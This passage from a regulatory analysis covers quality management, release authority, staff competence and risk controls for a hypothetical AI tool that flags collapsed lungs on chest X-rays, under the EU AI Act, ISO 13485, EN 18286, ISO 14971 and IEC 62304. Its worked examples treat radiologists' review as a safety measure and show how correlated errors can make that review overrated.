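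Article 17 covers human oversight only indirectly, by requiring the company to state how it will comply with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight under Article 14. A company could therefore complete its accountability framework without making anyone responsible for whether radiologists can understand and dismiss a flag. The interface designer may assume that the risk manager has considered this, while the risk manager assumes that the usability tests covered it. The company can name one person responsible for oversight in a single line of the framework.

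### Three ways of adding the AI duties

The cheapest route is to extend the existing ISO 13485 system. Article 17 of the AI Act lets companies already under sectoral quality rules add the new subjects to their existing system, and Aboy, Minssen and Vayena (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, expect device makers to do so. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, reach the same conclusion after the 2026 amendment. Staff keep one procedure for changes and one for complaints, so they don't have to decide which system a problem belongs to. However, Aboy and colleagues warn that requirements that look alike in the two laws may mean different things, and that small companies in particular may lack the people to notice. For example, "risk" in ISO 14971 covers harm to people, property or the environment, while the AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights. If the tool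 misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men, a team that looks only at the average number of missed cases may overlook possible discrimination.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 has other advantages. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the X-ray company could manage its own use of coding assistants under the same system as the product it sells. It requires leadership, an AI policy, assigned roles and an assessment of the AI system's impact. Customers outside healthcare may also recognise the certificate. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but it has no legal recognition under the AI Act, though some companies may assume otherwise. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office judged that the standard only partly matched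 the final Act, so it stayed out of the harmonisation process. The notified body will therefore still want to see how a certified company meets Article 17.

The third route is EN 18286:2026, a standard written for Article 17. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public enquiry on the draft, prEN 18286, ended in January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication of the final standard on 30 July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). This makes it the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, and companies that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it enters into force.

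CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* went out for enquiry in October 2025, and the committee could still change the wording before publication. The draft defined quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, leaving out the customer expectations that count under ordinary quality standards. It required the company to define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system, and to put one specific role in charge of overseeing risk management and approving risk control measures. The company also had to specify verifiable requirements for each system, including requirements for human oversight. Unlike ISO 13485, the draft expressly required an extra review of the quality management system whenever the investigation of a serious incident found that system inadequate.

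ISO 13485 requires independence for people who verify work, but the draft's clause on roles had no equivalent requirement. Under the closest provision, top management was to ensure that people in other roles could do their work effectively. The draft also described a confidential channel for staff to report concerns, with power to investigate and protection from reprisals, but it used the word "can", which in standards makes the channel optional.

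These routes overlap. According to its introduction, the draft of EN 18286 did not require a second quality management system, and it recommended that device makers build its requirements into their existing ISO 13485 processes. The X-ray company would probably do best to keep its ISO 13485 system and use EN 18286 as a checklist for what to add. It would have to do some of the mapping itself, because the draft had annexes comparing it with ISO 9001 (the general quality standard) and ISO/IEC 42001 but none for ISO 13485. The legal requirements may also change, and a few added procedures would be easier to adapt than a second system. The Commission may limit Article 17 for products whose own law protects people equally well, and the proposed revision of device law could stop the article from applying directly.

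EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14. According to Nannini and colleagues, a different standard, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, logging and transparency. It was still a working draft in early 2026. A company can now use a harmonised standard to show that it has made someone responsible for oversight, but it has to find its own evidence for the design of that oversight.

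### A release table for the X-ray tool

None of these documents specifies who should release an update, so the company has to decide, and a single page is enough to record the decision. Suppose it has sixty employees, six of whom have a part in releases. The head of product is responsible for revenue and proposes updates, and the head of development builds them. The clinical safety lead is a radiologist who judges what an error would do to patients. The head of quality is also the management representative. The regulatory manager is the person responsible for regulatory compliance, and the chief executive is above them all.

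| Situation | Who may release | Who may block | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, within limits the company set and the notified body assessed in advance | Head of quality, after the regulatory manager confirms the conformity check | Head of quality, clinical safety lead or regulatory manager, each alone | Hospitals, before installation, with the new performance figures |
| Model outside those limits, or a change to how radiologists see or dismiss flags | Chief executive, on the written advice of all three blockers, and after the notified body's approval where the law requires it | The same three, each alone | Notified body before release; hospitals in time to retrain staff |
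| New intended purpose, such as use in children | Nobody, until the company has completed a new assessment | The same three, and the notified body by refusing certification | Hospitals, that the present version remains for adults only |
| A supplier changes a model on which the tool depends | Nobody, until the company has tested it as its own update | The same three, and the head of development | Regulatory manager, on the day the supplier gives notice |
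| Performance falls without any update, for instance after a hospital buys new X-ray machines | Continued use there needs the clinical safety lead's written agreement | Clinical safety lead or head of quality, by suspending the tool at that hospital | The hospital at once; other hospitals with the same machines |
| A released version is missing cases it should find | Head of quality may withdraw it alone | Nobody may block a withdrawal | Hospitals at once; authorities and notified body within the legal deadlines |

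The head of product does not appear in the two middle columns. He can argue for a release, supply evidence and complain to the chief executive about delay. Silence never counts as consent, so if the clinical safety lead is on holiday, a deputy with the same authority must approve an update before it goes out. The software that delivers updates to hospitals should block any release that lacks the signatures the page requires, because otherwise a developer could release a new model from his own laptop.

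Limits set in advance need more work than the first row suggests. Under the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the company could describe planned changes in its technical documentation, with numerical limits for the tests and an assessment of the changes' cumulative effect. The cumulative effect is easy to neglect. If each update may add up to five false flags per 1,000 X-rays, six releases could add thirty even if each stays within its limit. The company should therefore compare each new version with both the last release and the first version the notified body assessed.

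The row about suppliers addresses a problem that Khan and Saeed describe. When the original developer retrains a general-purpose model inside a medical product, the model's behaviour with patients may change without anyone at the hospital doing anything. Khan and Saeed recommend using the purchase contract to deal with missing supplier documentation. The X-ray company should also use the contract to require notice of changes and, preferably, to secure the right to stay on the old version until it has finished testing.

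The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses a measure that separates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The measure comes from rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, not from medical device rules, but it is a useful check on the X-ray company's table. The head of product would own the risks of what he wants to sell, the head of quality and the clinical safety lead would support and monitor him, and the board would oversee the whole. The table assigns nobody to assurance, the job of telling the board whether the other three are working. An internal auditor who takes no part in releases could do it, or a small company could hire an auditor for a few days a year.

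### When the person who can say no depends on the person who wants a yes

Suppose instead that the head of quality reports to the head of product, whose bonus depends on getting the update into forty hospitals by the end of the quarter. The late tests show too many false flags on portable machines. The table lists her authority to block the release, but he approves her budget and her pay. He suggests releasing on time with a warning in the instructions, and she signs. The records correctly show that a competent person with documented authority reviewed and accepted the results. The tool then interrupts radiologists with false flags, and few of them will read the warning.

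Investigators have documented reporting lines like this in other fields. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven people, the presidential commission found that two NASA centres had placed their safety and quality offices under the organisations they were supposed to check. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against flying in the cold. A senior manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then withdrew its objection.

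Theranos, the American blood-testing company, is a closer parallel to Article 15. US law makes a laboratory's director responsible for the quality of its tests. Adam Rosendorff, who held that post, later testified that he had asked the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, to delay the public launch in 2013 because the tests were not ready. She went ahead. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from its own testing machines. Rosendorff had the title and qualifications the law required, but he could not decide the launch date. Investigators study disasters, so we can't learn from these cases how often a poor reporting line does no harm. They do show that a person can have a formal duty to protect safety but very little power to do it.

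The head of quality should report to the chief executive, and her pay should not depend on sales or release dates. If the chief executive overrules a decision to block a release, he should record the override and his reasons in writing, and the board should see that record at the next management review. The chief executive should have no power to overrule the regulatory manager when she can't confirm the conformity check. Counting blocked releases also helps, because a company that has released thirty updates without holding one back may be very good at development, or the staff who can block releases may have been discouraged from doing so.

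Giving people independent power to block a release can also harm patients, because hospitals go on using the older version while the company argues about false flags. In the example, that version misses ten collapsed lungs in a hundred rather than five. The people with this power have a reason to be too cautious, since they are likely to be blamed for a bad release and much less likely to be blamed for patients whom a better version would have helped. A block should therefore come with written reasons, a statement of what evidence would lift it, and a date for the next decision.

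In a start-up of eight people, the founder may be chief executive, head of product and largest shareholder, so changing whom the head of quality reports to makes no difference. The law lets such a company use an outside person responsible for regulatory compliance, who has a reputation beyond the firm, but the founder pays that person's fee and can decline to renew the contract. The company can also give a non-executive director or an outside clinician the power to block a release, under a written agreement that the founder can't cancel while a block is in force. The notified body provides another check, but it doesn't see every routine update before release.

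## Showing that the company's staff are competent

The people listed in the release table can use their authority well only if they understand what they are approving. A head of quality who can't interpret test results will probably sign whatever the developers submit. Clause 6.2 of ISO 13485 covers staff competence, and ISO 14971 adds a shorter clause for people who work on risk.

Greenlight Guru's *Understanding ISO 13485 Training and Competency Requirements* reproduces clause 6.2, which covers all personnel whose work affects product quality. At the X-ray company, these include the engineers, the radiologists who mark collapsed lungs on the training images, and the technician who connects the tool to a hospital's image archive. The company must determine what competence each kind of work requires, provide training or take other action to achieve or maintain it, and evaluate whether that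 action worked. It must also make staff aware of how their work contributes to quality and keep records of their education, training, skills and experience.

For example, radiologists who label images need to be able to tell the edge of a lung from a fold of skin, and to mark it the way the company's instructions describe. The training might be a half-day session with fifty examples. To evaluate it, the company could ask the radiologists to label another hundred images for which two senior colleagues have already agreed on the correct labels. To raise awareness, it could show them how mislabelling a skin fold causes the tool to raise false alarms. The FDA's old training rule, which Greenlight Guru compares with clause 6.2, was more specific about awareness. It required staff to learn which device defects could result from doing their own jobs badly. ISO 13485 has no such wording, but the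 company should keep the practice.

Clause 6.2 bases competence on education, training, skills and experience, most of which a company can document without watching anyone work. ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard whose definitions ISO 13485 adopts, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge, and skills to achieve intended results", in the wording quoted by FDA's *MDSAP QMS Training Procedure*. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that the agency brought these definitions into American law together with ISO 13485. An attendance sheet therefore proves that training took place, but the company must still check whether the person can do the work. According to a note to clause 6.2, the method of checking is proportionate to the risk of the work. A signature may be enough for training on a new document template, but not for training on labelling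 images.

Auditors check staff competence. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Under the programme's 2024 audit guide, auditors should confirm that the company has determined the necessary competences and, where appropriate, read the training records of employees whose work contributed to a fault. The regulators revised the guide in February 2026, but its tasks still follow the clauses of ISO 13485, according to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026). MedDeviceGuide, a website for practitioners, lists missing evaluations of effectiveness and training completed after the work among the typical findings. Both are faults in the records, so an auditor can find them without knowing anything about X-rays.

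Clause 4.3 of ISO 14971 requires everyone who performs risk management tasks to be competent. Where appropriate, they must know the particular device, how people use it, the technologies in it and risk management techniques. Few individuals know all four, so in practice a company meets the clause with a team.

Neither clause sets a minimum degree, a pass mark or an interval after which competence lapses, and the company decides who judges competence. This is defensible because the standards apply to makers of syringes as well as makers of neural networks, and any fixed requirement would be wrong for most of them. But it also lets a company define the necessary competence as whatever its present staff have. The best protection is to write the requirement for a role before considering who will fill it.

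### What machine learning adds

The first detailed guidance on competence for machine learning came from AAMI, the American association for medical instrumentation, and the British standards body BSI. AAMI (2023) announced their joint guide, AAMI TIR34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* notes that the guide has an annex on the qualifications of personnel. Pat Baird of the AAMI committee told the trade magazine TechNation that the subject deserved an annex because, in the literature on machine learning failures, development teams often had data but lacked knowledge. He said their assumptions about how people would use the product were logical but wrong.

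For example, many chest X-rays of a collapsed lung in hospital archives come from patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that lets the air out. A model trained on them can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. It will then do well in tests on similar images but miss the untreated patients who most need to be flagged. A data scientist may see nothing wrong with the test results, but a radiologist who looks through a few dozen of the images would probably notice the drains.

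ISO (2026) published its own guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June. ISO's final draft, on which members voted until 21 May, recommends that the risk team's knowledge span the relevant parts of the product's life cycle, including the quality of the training and test data and what the data mean in clinical practice. The team should include people who understand:

- good machine learning practice and how developers build models;
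- the computers and networks on which the device will run, and their security;
- simulation and the testing of algorithms;
- software validation;
- usability engineering, including how explanations on the screen can bias a user's reading of the output;
- the clinical workflow, and whether the results are relevant in practice.

The last two matter most for human oversight, because these people are best placed to notice that a radiologist will misread a flag or have no time to question it. By contrast, the draft has nothing specific to machine learning on management responsibilities and refers readers to the general guidance.

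ISO/TS 24971-2 is guidance and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. BSI has issued the European version in Britain (*Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971*). But no harmonised standard under the MDR deals specifically with machine learning, according to Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*, so a company that follows ISO/TS 24971-2 gains no presumption of conformity from it. The institute prefers the document to the AAMI and BSI guide and recommends it especially as a checklist, though it finds some of the concepts inconsistent. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF warns against using it as a checklist because it names problems such as sample size, the reliability of labels and the threshold for detecting drift, but rarely explains how to measure them.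 The X-ray company therefore needs a statistician as well as the document.

The specification excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF objects that these also fit the specification's definition of machine learning. The X-ray tool, which sorts images into two groups, is clearly covered, but a function that used a language model to draft the radiologist's report would not be. Regulators are still adding their own guidance. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) builds on earlier principles that stress multidisciplinary expertise. A usability standard for AI devices, IEC 62366-3, is still in development.

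### A competence matrix for the X-ray tool

A competence matrix lists each role, what the person in that role must be able to do, and how the company knows they can. The matrix below covers five roles. The company would add rows for IT security, software validation and anyone else whose work affects the tool.

| Role | Must be able to | Evidence accepted | Test of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
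| Machine-learning engineer | Build training and test sets that resemble the patients in real hospitals | Relevant degree or equivalent work; a past project that a senior colleague has reviewed | Finds faults planted in a data set, such as chest drains in most of the positive images |
| Clinical safety lead | Judge what an error would do to a patient | Specialist registration; still reports chest X-rays every week | Grades 30 past errors by severity, and two outside radiologists grade them separately |
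| Statistician | Decide how many images a test needs and what its results support | Degree in statistics; earlier work on diagnostic studies | Finds the known mistake in an old analysis, such as counting five images of one patient as five patients |
| Usability specialist | Notice when the screen misleads a radiologist | Training in IEC 62366-1; test sessions run under supervision | Lists the use errors in a recorded session, for comparison with a list that two colleagues agreed beforehand |
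| Complaints reviewer | Recognise a possible missed pneumothorax in a vague complaint | Training in the reporting rules; six months of supervised work | Sorts 20 old complaints, three of which the company had to report to the authorities |

Each test gives the person a real task whose answer someone else already knows. The company should set the pass mark in advance and decide what happens to those who fall short. Usually they can keep working under supervision, but they should not sign off a release. A pass should also expire when the work changes. For example, a test on X-rays from adults does not show that an engineer can handle X-rays from children.

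Passing a small test is weak evidence of competence. A complaints reviewer who normally misses one reportable complaint in five still has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of spotting all three in the test. The company would learn more by slipping an old complaint into his ordinary work every week or two and keeping a running count of his results. This also avoids the extra care people take when they know they are being tested, though the company should tell him that it does this from time to time.

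Severity grades need to be treated differently because they have no single right answer. If the clinical safety lead rates an error as minor and both outside radiologists rate it as serious, she may be wrong, or she may know something about the tool that they don't. Discussing the disagreement is more useful than scoring her grade, and the company should keep a note of the discussion.

### Outside experts and small companies

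A company of sixty people may not employ a statistician and probably buys its image labels from a specialist firm, but it must still show that the people doing outsourced work are competent. In its 2024 rule, the FDA treats consulting and testing as purchased services, and requires the company to work out what it needs and assess whether the consultant can provide it. Under clause 7.4 of ISO 13485, this assessment must reflect the supplier's effect on quality and the risk of the device, and the company must repeat it over time. Brazil has stricter requirements for consultants who advise on matters such as design. According to the MDSAP audit guide, manufacturers there must make sure that these consultants are properly qualified and formally engage them as suppliers.

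The main danger with the labelling firm is that people the company hasn't assessed will do the work. The firm may present the CVs of three senior radiologists and then give the images to trainees. The contract should therefore require the firm to record who labelled each image and to disclose any subcontracting. The company can also mix images with agreed labels into every batch and calculate each labeller's error rate on them.

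In a start-up of eight people, one person may fill three rows of the matrix, which the standards allow if that person meets the requirements of all three. The FDA accepts that small manufacturers can tailor design reviews to their needs, although the principles still apply to them. It also says that anyone can read ISO 13485 free of charge on the website of ANSI, the American standards institute. A start-up will find it harder to judge skills that none of its staff have. For example, a founder who hires a statistician for three days a month has no colleague who could tell whether the statistician is good. The founder could pay a university statistician for a few hours to set the exercise in the table and mark the answers.

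### When software does part of the work

Clause 6.2 is about personnel, but AI tools now do some of the work it covers. At the X-ray company, a coding assistant may write much of a new version, and a language model may compare the risk file with the test reports and list what is missing. Hardian Health's *Validating software and AI tools in your QMS* lists general-purpose tools such as Claude and ChatGPT in its inventory of software used to draft, review or check quality documents.

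Listing such a tool in the competence matrix would be a mistake, because it can't be held accountable for its work and its supplier may replace it overnight with a model that behaves differently under the same name. Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 already covers such tools. I3CGlobal's *Validation of Software* quotes the clause as requiring the company to validate the application of software used in the quality management system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. Johner Institute's *Validating ChatGPT* confirms that this rule applies to systems based on language models when a manufacturer uses them in its quality processes. It adds that the company has to validate the use of the tool for a particular job, not the model itself. A language model validated for checking test reports therefore needs separate validation before the company uses it to read complaints.

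The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance recommends that the effort to establish confidence in software for production or quality management depend on the risk. An older guide, ISO's *Medical device software — Part 2* (2017), covers the same kinds of software and excludes software that is part of a device. Code that an assistant writes for the X-ray tool becomes part of a device, so it also has to go through the reviews and tests that IEC 62304 requires, like code written by a person.

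Validation can be more extensive than a competence assessment, because a company can test a tool on a thousand old documents in an afternoon but could never ask that of an employee. However, a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. Knott and colleagues describe proposals to manage this statistically, by limiting how far the output may vary and monitoring it continuously. They also report an American hospital study in which a language model extracted quality measures from patient records and agreed with the human reviewers in 90 per cent of cases. When the two disagreed, experts found that the human had made an error in 40 per cent of those cases. The study is from 2025 or earlier, and current models are more capable, but its results still caution against assuming that either the tool or the employee is correct when comparing them.

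*Foreseeable Challenges in Qualifying Deep Learning-Based Automated Inspections of Class III Medical Devices*, by Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), examines the most demanding case. Class III devices include pacemakers and heart valves, and factories still rely mainly on people to inspect them for defects. By one estimate cited in the paper, human error causes about a third of all faults in device and drug manufacturing. Deep learning can take over inspections that depend on judgement because it learns from images that experts have labelled. The paper is a technical assessment and not a trial, so it doesn't show whether the software inspects better than people do, but it provides a useful method for finding out.

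A common formula for sizing the validation test is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where R is the proportion of defects the inspection must catch, C is the confidence the company wants that it does, and n is the number of defects the software must catch in a row. High-risk inspections typically use 99 per cent for R and 95 per cent for C, which gives 299. Software that caught exactly 99 per cent of defects would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching 299 in a row. Good practice is for a quarter to a half of the test items to be defective, so the whole test would need roughly 600 to 1,200 items. Real defects are rare in these factories, so companies may have to make artificial ones.

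Before this test, Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend running the software in the factory for perhaps two or three months while the human inspectors work as usual. The company hides the software's output from the inspectors because they might start to agree with it. It then compares the software's results with the inspectors' and goes on to validation only if the software has done as well as expected. The X-ray company could test its document checker the same way. The head of quality would review the release file as usual, the language model would check it separately, and someone else would settle the differences without knowing which review each point came from.

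If the company then lets the tool do the checking and has a person review its results, that person needs training on how to operate the tool and on its limitations. She also has to be able to do the underlying task well enough to recognise a wrong answer that reads like a right one. For example, the coding assistant might write the function that imports images on the assumption that bright areas are stored as high numbers. Most X-ray machines store them this way, but some do the reverse. If the assistant also wrote the tests, they rest on the same assumption and all of them pass. Only a reviewer who knows how X-ray files work will ask about the other machines. Pictures that highlight which part of an image influenced a model won't replace this knowledge, since Zanon Diaz and colleagues consider such explanation tools too subjective and too hard to reproduce for formal quality assurance.

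The formula for inspection software also applies to reviewers. A company can show with 95 per cent confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90 per cent of the tool's errors if she finds 29 planted errors in a row. At two planted errors a week, this takes about fifteen weeks. Showing the 99 per cent that factories expect of inspection software would take 299 errors in a row and almost three years. Hardly any company has such evidence about its human reviewers, although many rely on them as the safeguard that makes an AI tool acceptable.

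AI tools also weaken experience, one of the four things on which clause 6.2 bases competence. A developer who has spent five years accepting an assistant's suggestions may have learned much less than one who spent that time writing and repairing code, yet their CVs look the same. Junior staff used to learn judgement by doing the routine work that the tools now do. Clause 6.2 requires the company to maintain competence as well as achieve it, so the X-ray company has good reason to have reviewers do some work without the tool and to base their competence records on that work.

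## Counting a clinician's check as a safety measure

The company's competence matrix covers people it employs or pays, but the X-ray tool's safety also depends on radiologists who work for somebody else. The company records their role in its risk management file, where ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to document what could go wrong and what it has done about it. An entry might read "Tool misses a pneumothorax. Control: radiologist reads every image." This counts human oversight as a safety measure, though the entry doesn't use the word "oversight". The estimate of how much the radiologist's check reduces the risk can determine whether the product is safe enough to sell.

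### From hazard to harm

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the current edition of ISO 14971, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and harm is the injury or damage itself. For the X-ray tool, the hazard is a wrong result, which injures nobody by itself. The hazardous situation arises when a patient with a collapsed lung goes home untreated because his report is marked "normal". The harm is his death or lasting injury if the lung collapses further.

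Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a machine-readable format for risk files, explains how manufacturers often split the probability of harm in two. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, and the probability of harm is P = P1 × P2. The radiologist's reading affects P1, while P2 depends on factors such as the size of the collapse and whether the patient comes back when his breathing gets worse.

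The team has to decide where the hazardous situation begins. If it begins when the tool gives a wrong result, the radiologist's reading comes afterwards and belongs in P2. If it begins only when she also misses the error, her reading belongs in P1. Either choice works because the product of P1 and P2 is the same, but crediting her reading in both counts it twice. If she catches 80 per cent of the tool's misses, this makes the risk look five times smaller than it is.

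According to guidance published by BSI on applying ISO 14971 to software, much of software risk management consists of finding sequences of events that lead to hazardous situations and the points where something can interrupt them. A radiologist's reading is one obvious place to interrupt them, but a clinician can also pass the error on. *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, gives the example of software that flips an image during processing, so that the doctor mistakes one side of the body for the other and amputates the wrong leg. A risk file that lists "doctor reviews the image" as the control for this hazard relies on the person the error has misled.

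Gorczyca and colleagues also point out that the "probabilities" in risk files are often positions on a scale the company has chosen, such as "occasional" or "remote", rather than mathematical probabilities. On many of these scales, each step is a tenfold change. A team that moves a risk down one step because a radiologist reads the images has therefore assumed that she catches about 90 per cent of the errors, perhaps without anyone mentioning a figure.

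### The order of preference

ISO 14971 ranks the ways of controlling a risk. According to *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, an account of applying these standards to a radiotherapy unit, a manufacturer should prefer inherently safe design, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and only then safety information for users. The current edition of ISO 14971 also puts training, where appropriate, on the last level.

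The X-ray company could use all three. It could design the tool so that it can move an image up the reading list but cannot remove one or issue a report. It could add a lock that keeps a day's list open until a radiologist has opened every image. It could also state in the instructions that a radiologist must read every image, and offer a course on the kinds of collapse the tool tends to miss.

The radiologist's reading doesn't fit neatly on any level because it is something a person does at a hospital, not a property of the device. If the company only writes that she must do it, the control is information, the weakest kind. The lock is a protective measure and should be credited with getting the image onto her screen, but what she notices there depends on her skill, attention and time. Nobody does anything differently if the company ranks the check higher by calling it part of the design,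 on the grounds that the intended purpose leaves the final decision to a radiologist.

A European annex to the 2012 edition stated that manufacturers should not attribute any additional risk reduction to the bottom level, information given to users. The current European edition has no such rule, so the X-ray company may count its instructions and training, provided they work.

A tester can verify the lock simply by trying to close a list with an unread image on it. The company must also check that a control creates no new risks, for instance by finding out whether radiologists start clicking through images just to close the list. To show that the reading itself is effective, the company needs to measure the catch rate, which is the proportion of the tool's misses that radiologists find.

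Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, but the provider must still verify that oversight as a risk control within its risk management, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Of 10,000 chest X-rays, 200 show a collapsed lung. The tool flags 180 and misses 20. A radiologist then reads every image, and the table shows how many patients both she and the tool miss, depending on her catch rate. The last column shows the results if the company halves the tool's misses to 10.

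| Share of the tool's misses that the radiologist catches | Missed by both, present tool | Missed by both, improved tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 |

With the present tool, P1 is 4 in 10,000 if the radiologist catches 80 per cent and 10 in 10,000 if she catches half. Suppose that one in ten of these untreated patients comes to serious harm, so that P2 is 0.1. The overall risk is then one serious harm in 25,000 X-rays at the higher rate and one in 10,000 at the lower. (The calculation leaves out correct flags that the radiologist wrongly dismisses, which would add to both figures.)

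ISO 14971 does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Suppose the company's plan allows five missed patients per 10,000 X-rays. The present tool passes if radiologists catch at least 75 per cent of its misses, and fails if they catch 70 per cent. The software is the same in both cases, so the safety argument depends on the proportion of misses caught by radiologists whom the company doesn't employ.

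The catch rate is also the easiest part of the argument to change. In the table, raising it from 50 to 80 per cent saves six patients, while halving the tool's misses at a catch rate of 50 per cent saves five. Halving the misses might take the company a year and thousands of new images, but someone can change 50 to 80 in the file in an afternoon. A reviewer may not notice unless the file gives the figure's source.

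The risk-file format of Gorczyca and colleagues requires an argument for every control, with each branch ending in a concrete claim and a pointer to evidence that the company has carried it out. Software can then find risks that have no control, but it does not assess whether a control is adequate, which Gorczyca and colleagues consider far too hard to automate. An entry that cites the user manual as evidence for the radiologist's reading could be complete in form without showing an assessor how many collapsed lungs the radiologist finds.

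### When the tool and the reader miss the same images

A company without a measured catch rate might use one from another setting. Suppose a study shows that radiologists working without software find 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs, or 90 per cent. The company could reason that they will also find 90 per cent of the 20 that the tool misses, so that only two are missed by both. This assumes that the radiologists' errors are unrelated to the tool's, but both are likely to make errors on the same images.

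Suppose, again with invented figures, that 160 of the collapses are obvious and 40 are hard to see, perhaps because they are small and lie behind a rib. The tool misses 2 of the obvious ones and 18 of the hard ones, and so does the radiologist, though not necessarily the same ones. Because she misses 45 per cent of the hard cases, she can be expected to miss about 8 of the 18 that the tool missed, and almost none of the other 2. Together they miss about 8 patients, four times as many as the company calculated. She finds 90 per cent of collapsed lungs overall, but only about 60 per cent of those the tool misses.

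This calculation assumes that the radiologist ignores the tool. Automation bias would make the result worse, because she would look less carefully at images the tool had not flagged. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for organising oversight, gives a radiology example in which disagreement between the AI and the radiologist raises the perceived risk and leads to closer scrutiny. When both miss a collapse, they agree, so nothing prompts a second look.

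Conventional devices can often be designed so that a failure leaves some other signal. Gorczyca and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump whose vibrating alarm may break, leaving the patient unaware that he is getting too little insulin. A recurring flashing light, and a sound that starts if he doesn't respond, can alert him even if he doesn't suspect that the vibration has failed. A detection tool has no comparable signal for its own misses, because if it could detect them, it would have flagged the images.

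The company can still respond to shared errors by sorting its test images by difficulty and reporting the catch rate for small collapses separately. It can also look for images that the tool misses but radiologists usually find, where the check helps most, and focus training on images that both miss.

### Software safety classes

A clinician's check can also reduce the documentation a company has to produce. IEC 62304, the software life cycle standard, has three safety classes, and a company that doesn't assign one must treat its software as class C. Johner Institute explains the classes and their documents roughly as follows.

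| Class | What remains after controls outside the software | What the company must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or only acceptable risk | Software requirements, system tests, release |
| B | Unacceptable risk, but no serious injury | Also the architecture and the verification of units and their integration |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | Also the detailed design |

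The Johner Institute remarks that the wording is odd, because a company generally can't sell a device whose risks are unacceptable. The wording makes more sense given that the classification ignores safeguards inside the software. A routine that checks another routine in the same program may make the tool safer, but it doesn't lower the class.

Team-NB explained in 2013 that under the IEC standard's original 2006 edition, only hardware controls could lower the software's safety class, and only by one level. It expressly ruled out training and a doctor's review of the result. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) then made classification risk-based, and controls outside the software now include hardware, an independent software system and healthcare procedures. One of the Johner Institute's examples is a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. The institute adds that the manufacturer has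 to verify that such a check is effective, usually with usability tests.

A radiologist's reading makes a missed collapse less likely, but it doesn't make a collapse that she also misses any less dangerous. Class B requires that the remaining harm not be serious, so her check can't move the X-ray tool into that class. If the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, the software drops from Class C to Class A. Otherwise it stays in Class C.

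The drop to class A is harder to justify because the company must assume, for classification, that the probability of a software failure is 1. On a strict reading, this means assuming that the tool misses all 200 collapsed lungs rather than 20. A radiologist who catches 80 per cent would then leave 40 patients undiagnosed, far above the limit of five in the example. She would have to find at least 195 of the 200 to justify class A. A company that uses words such as "remote" instead of numbers may never do this calculation.

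Even if the company can justify class A, it gains little. It would no longer have to document the software's architecture or the tests of its parts, although the radiologist might have to catch an error there. Johner Institute advises manufacturers to develop all software professionally, which in its view automatically satisfies class C, and describes the standard as a minimum. No class provides evidence about the radiologist, because IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the finished device.

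### The second edition of IEC 62304

The second edition is still a draft. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reported that two levels would replace the three classes, with Level I roughly corresponding to A and Level II to B and C. The standard would also cover health software in general, not only medical device software. The first committee draft, in 2025, received almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. A German committee is discussing whether companies could in effect still distinguish B from C within Level II.

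The change that matters for clinicians is the new condition for Level I. According to *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, the IEC's design specification would reserve this level for software that a preliminary risk analysis shows cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. The X-ray tool clearly can contribute to one, however good its readers are. If this wording survives, the radiologist's check will no longer reduce the required documentation. An earlier draft, since withdrawn, would still have counted outside controls, so the committee may change its mind again.

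The specification would be an improvement because it would let the company keep counting the radiologist's check in its estimate of risk to patients, where the check matters, without using it as a reason to document its software less thoroughly.

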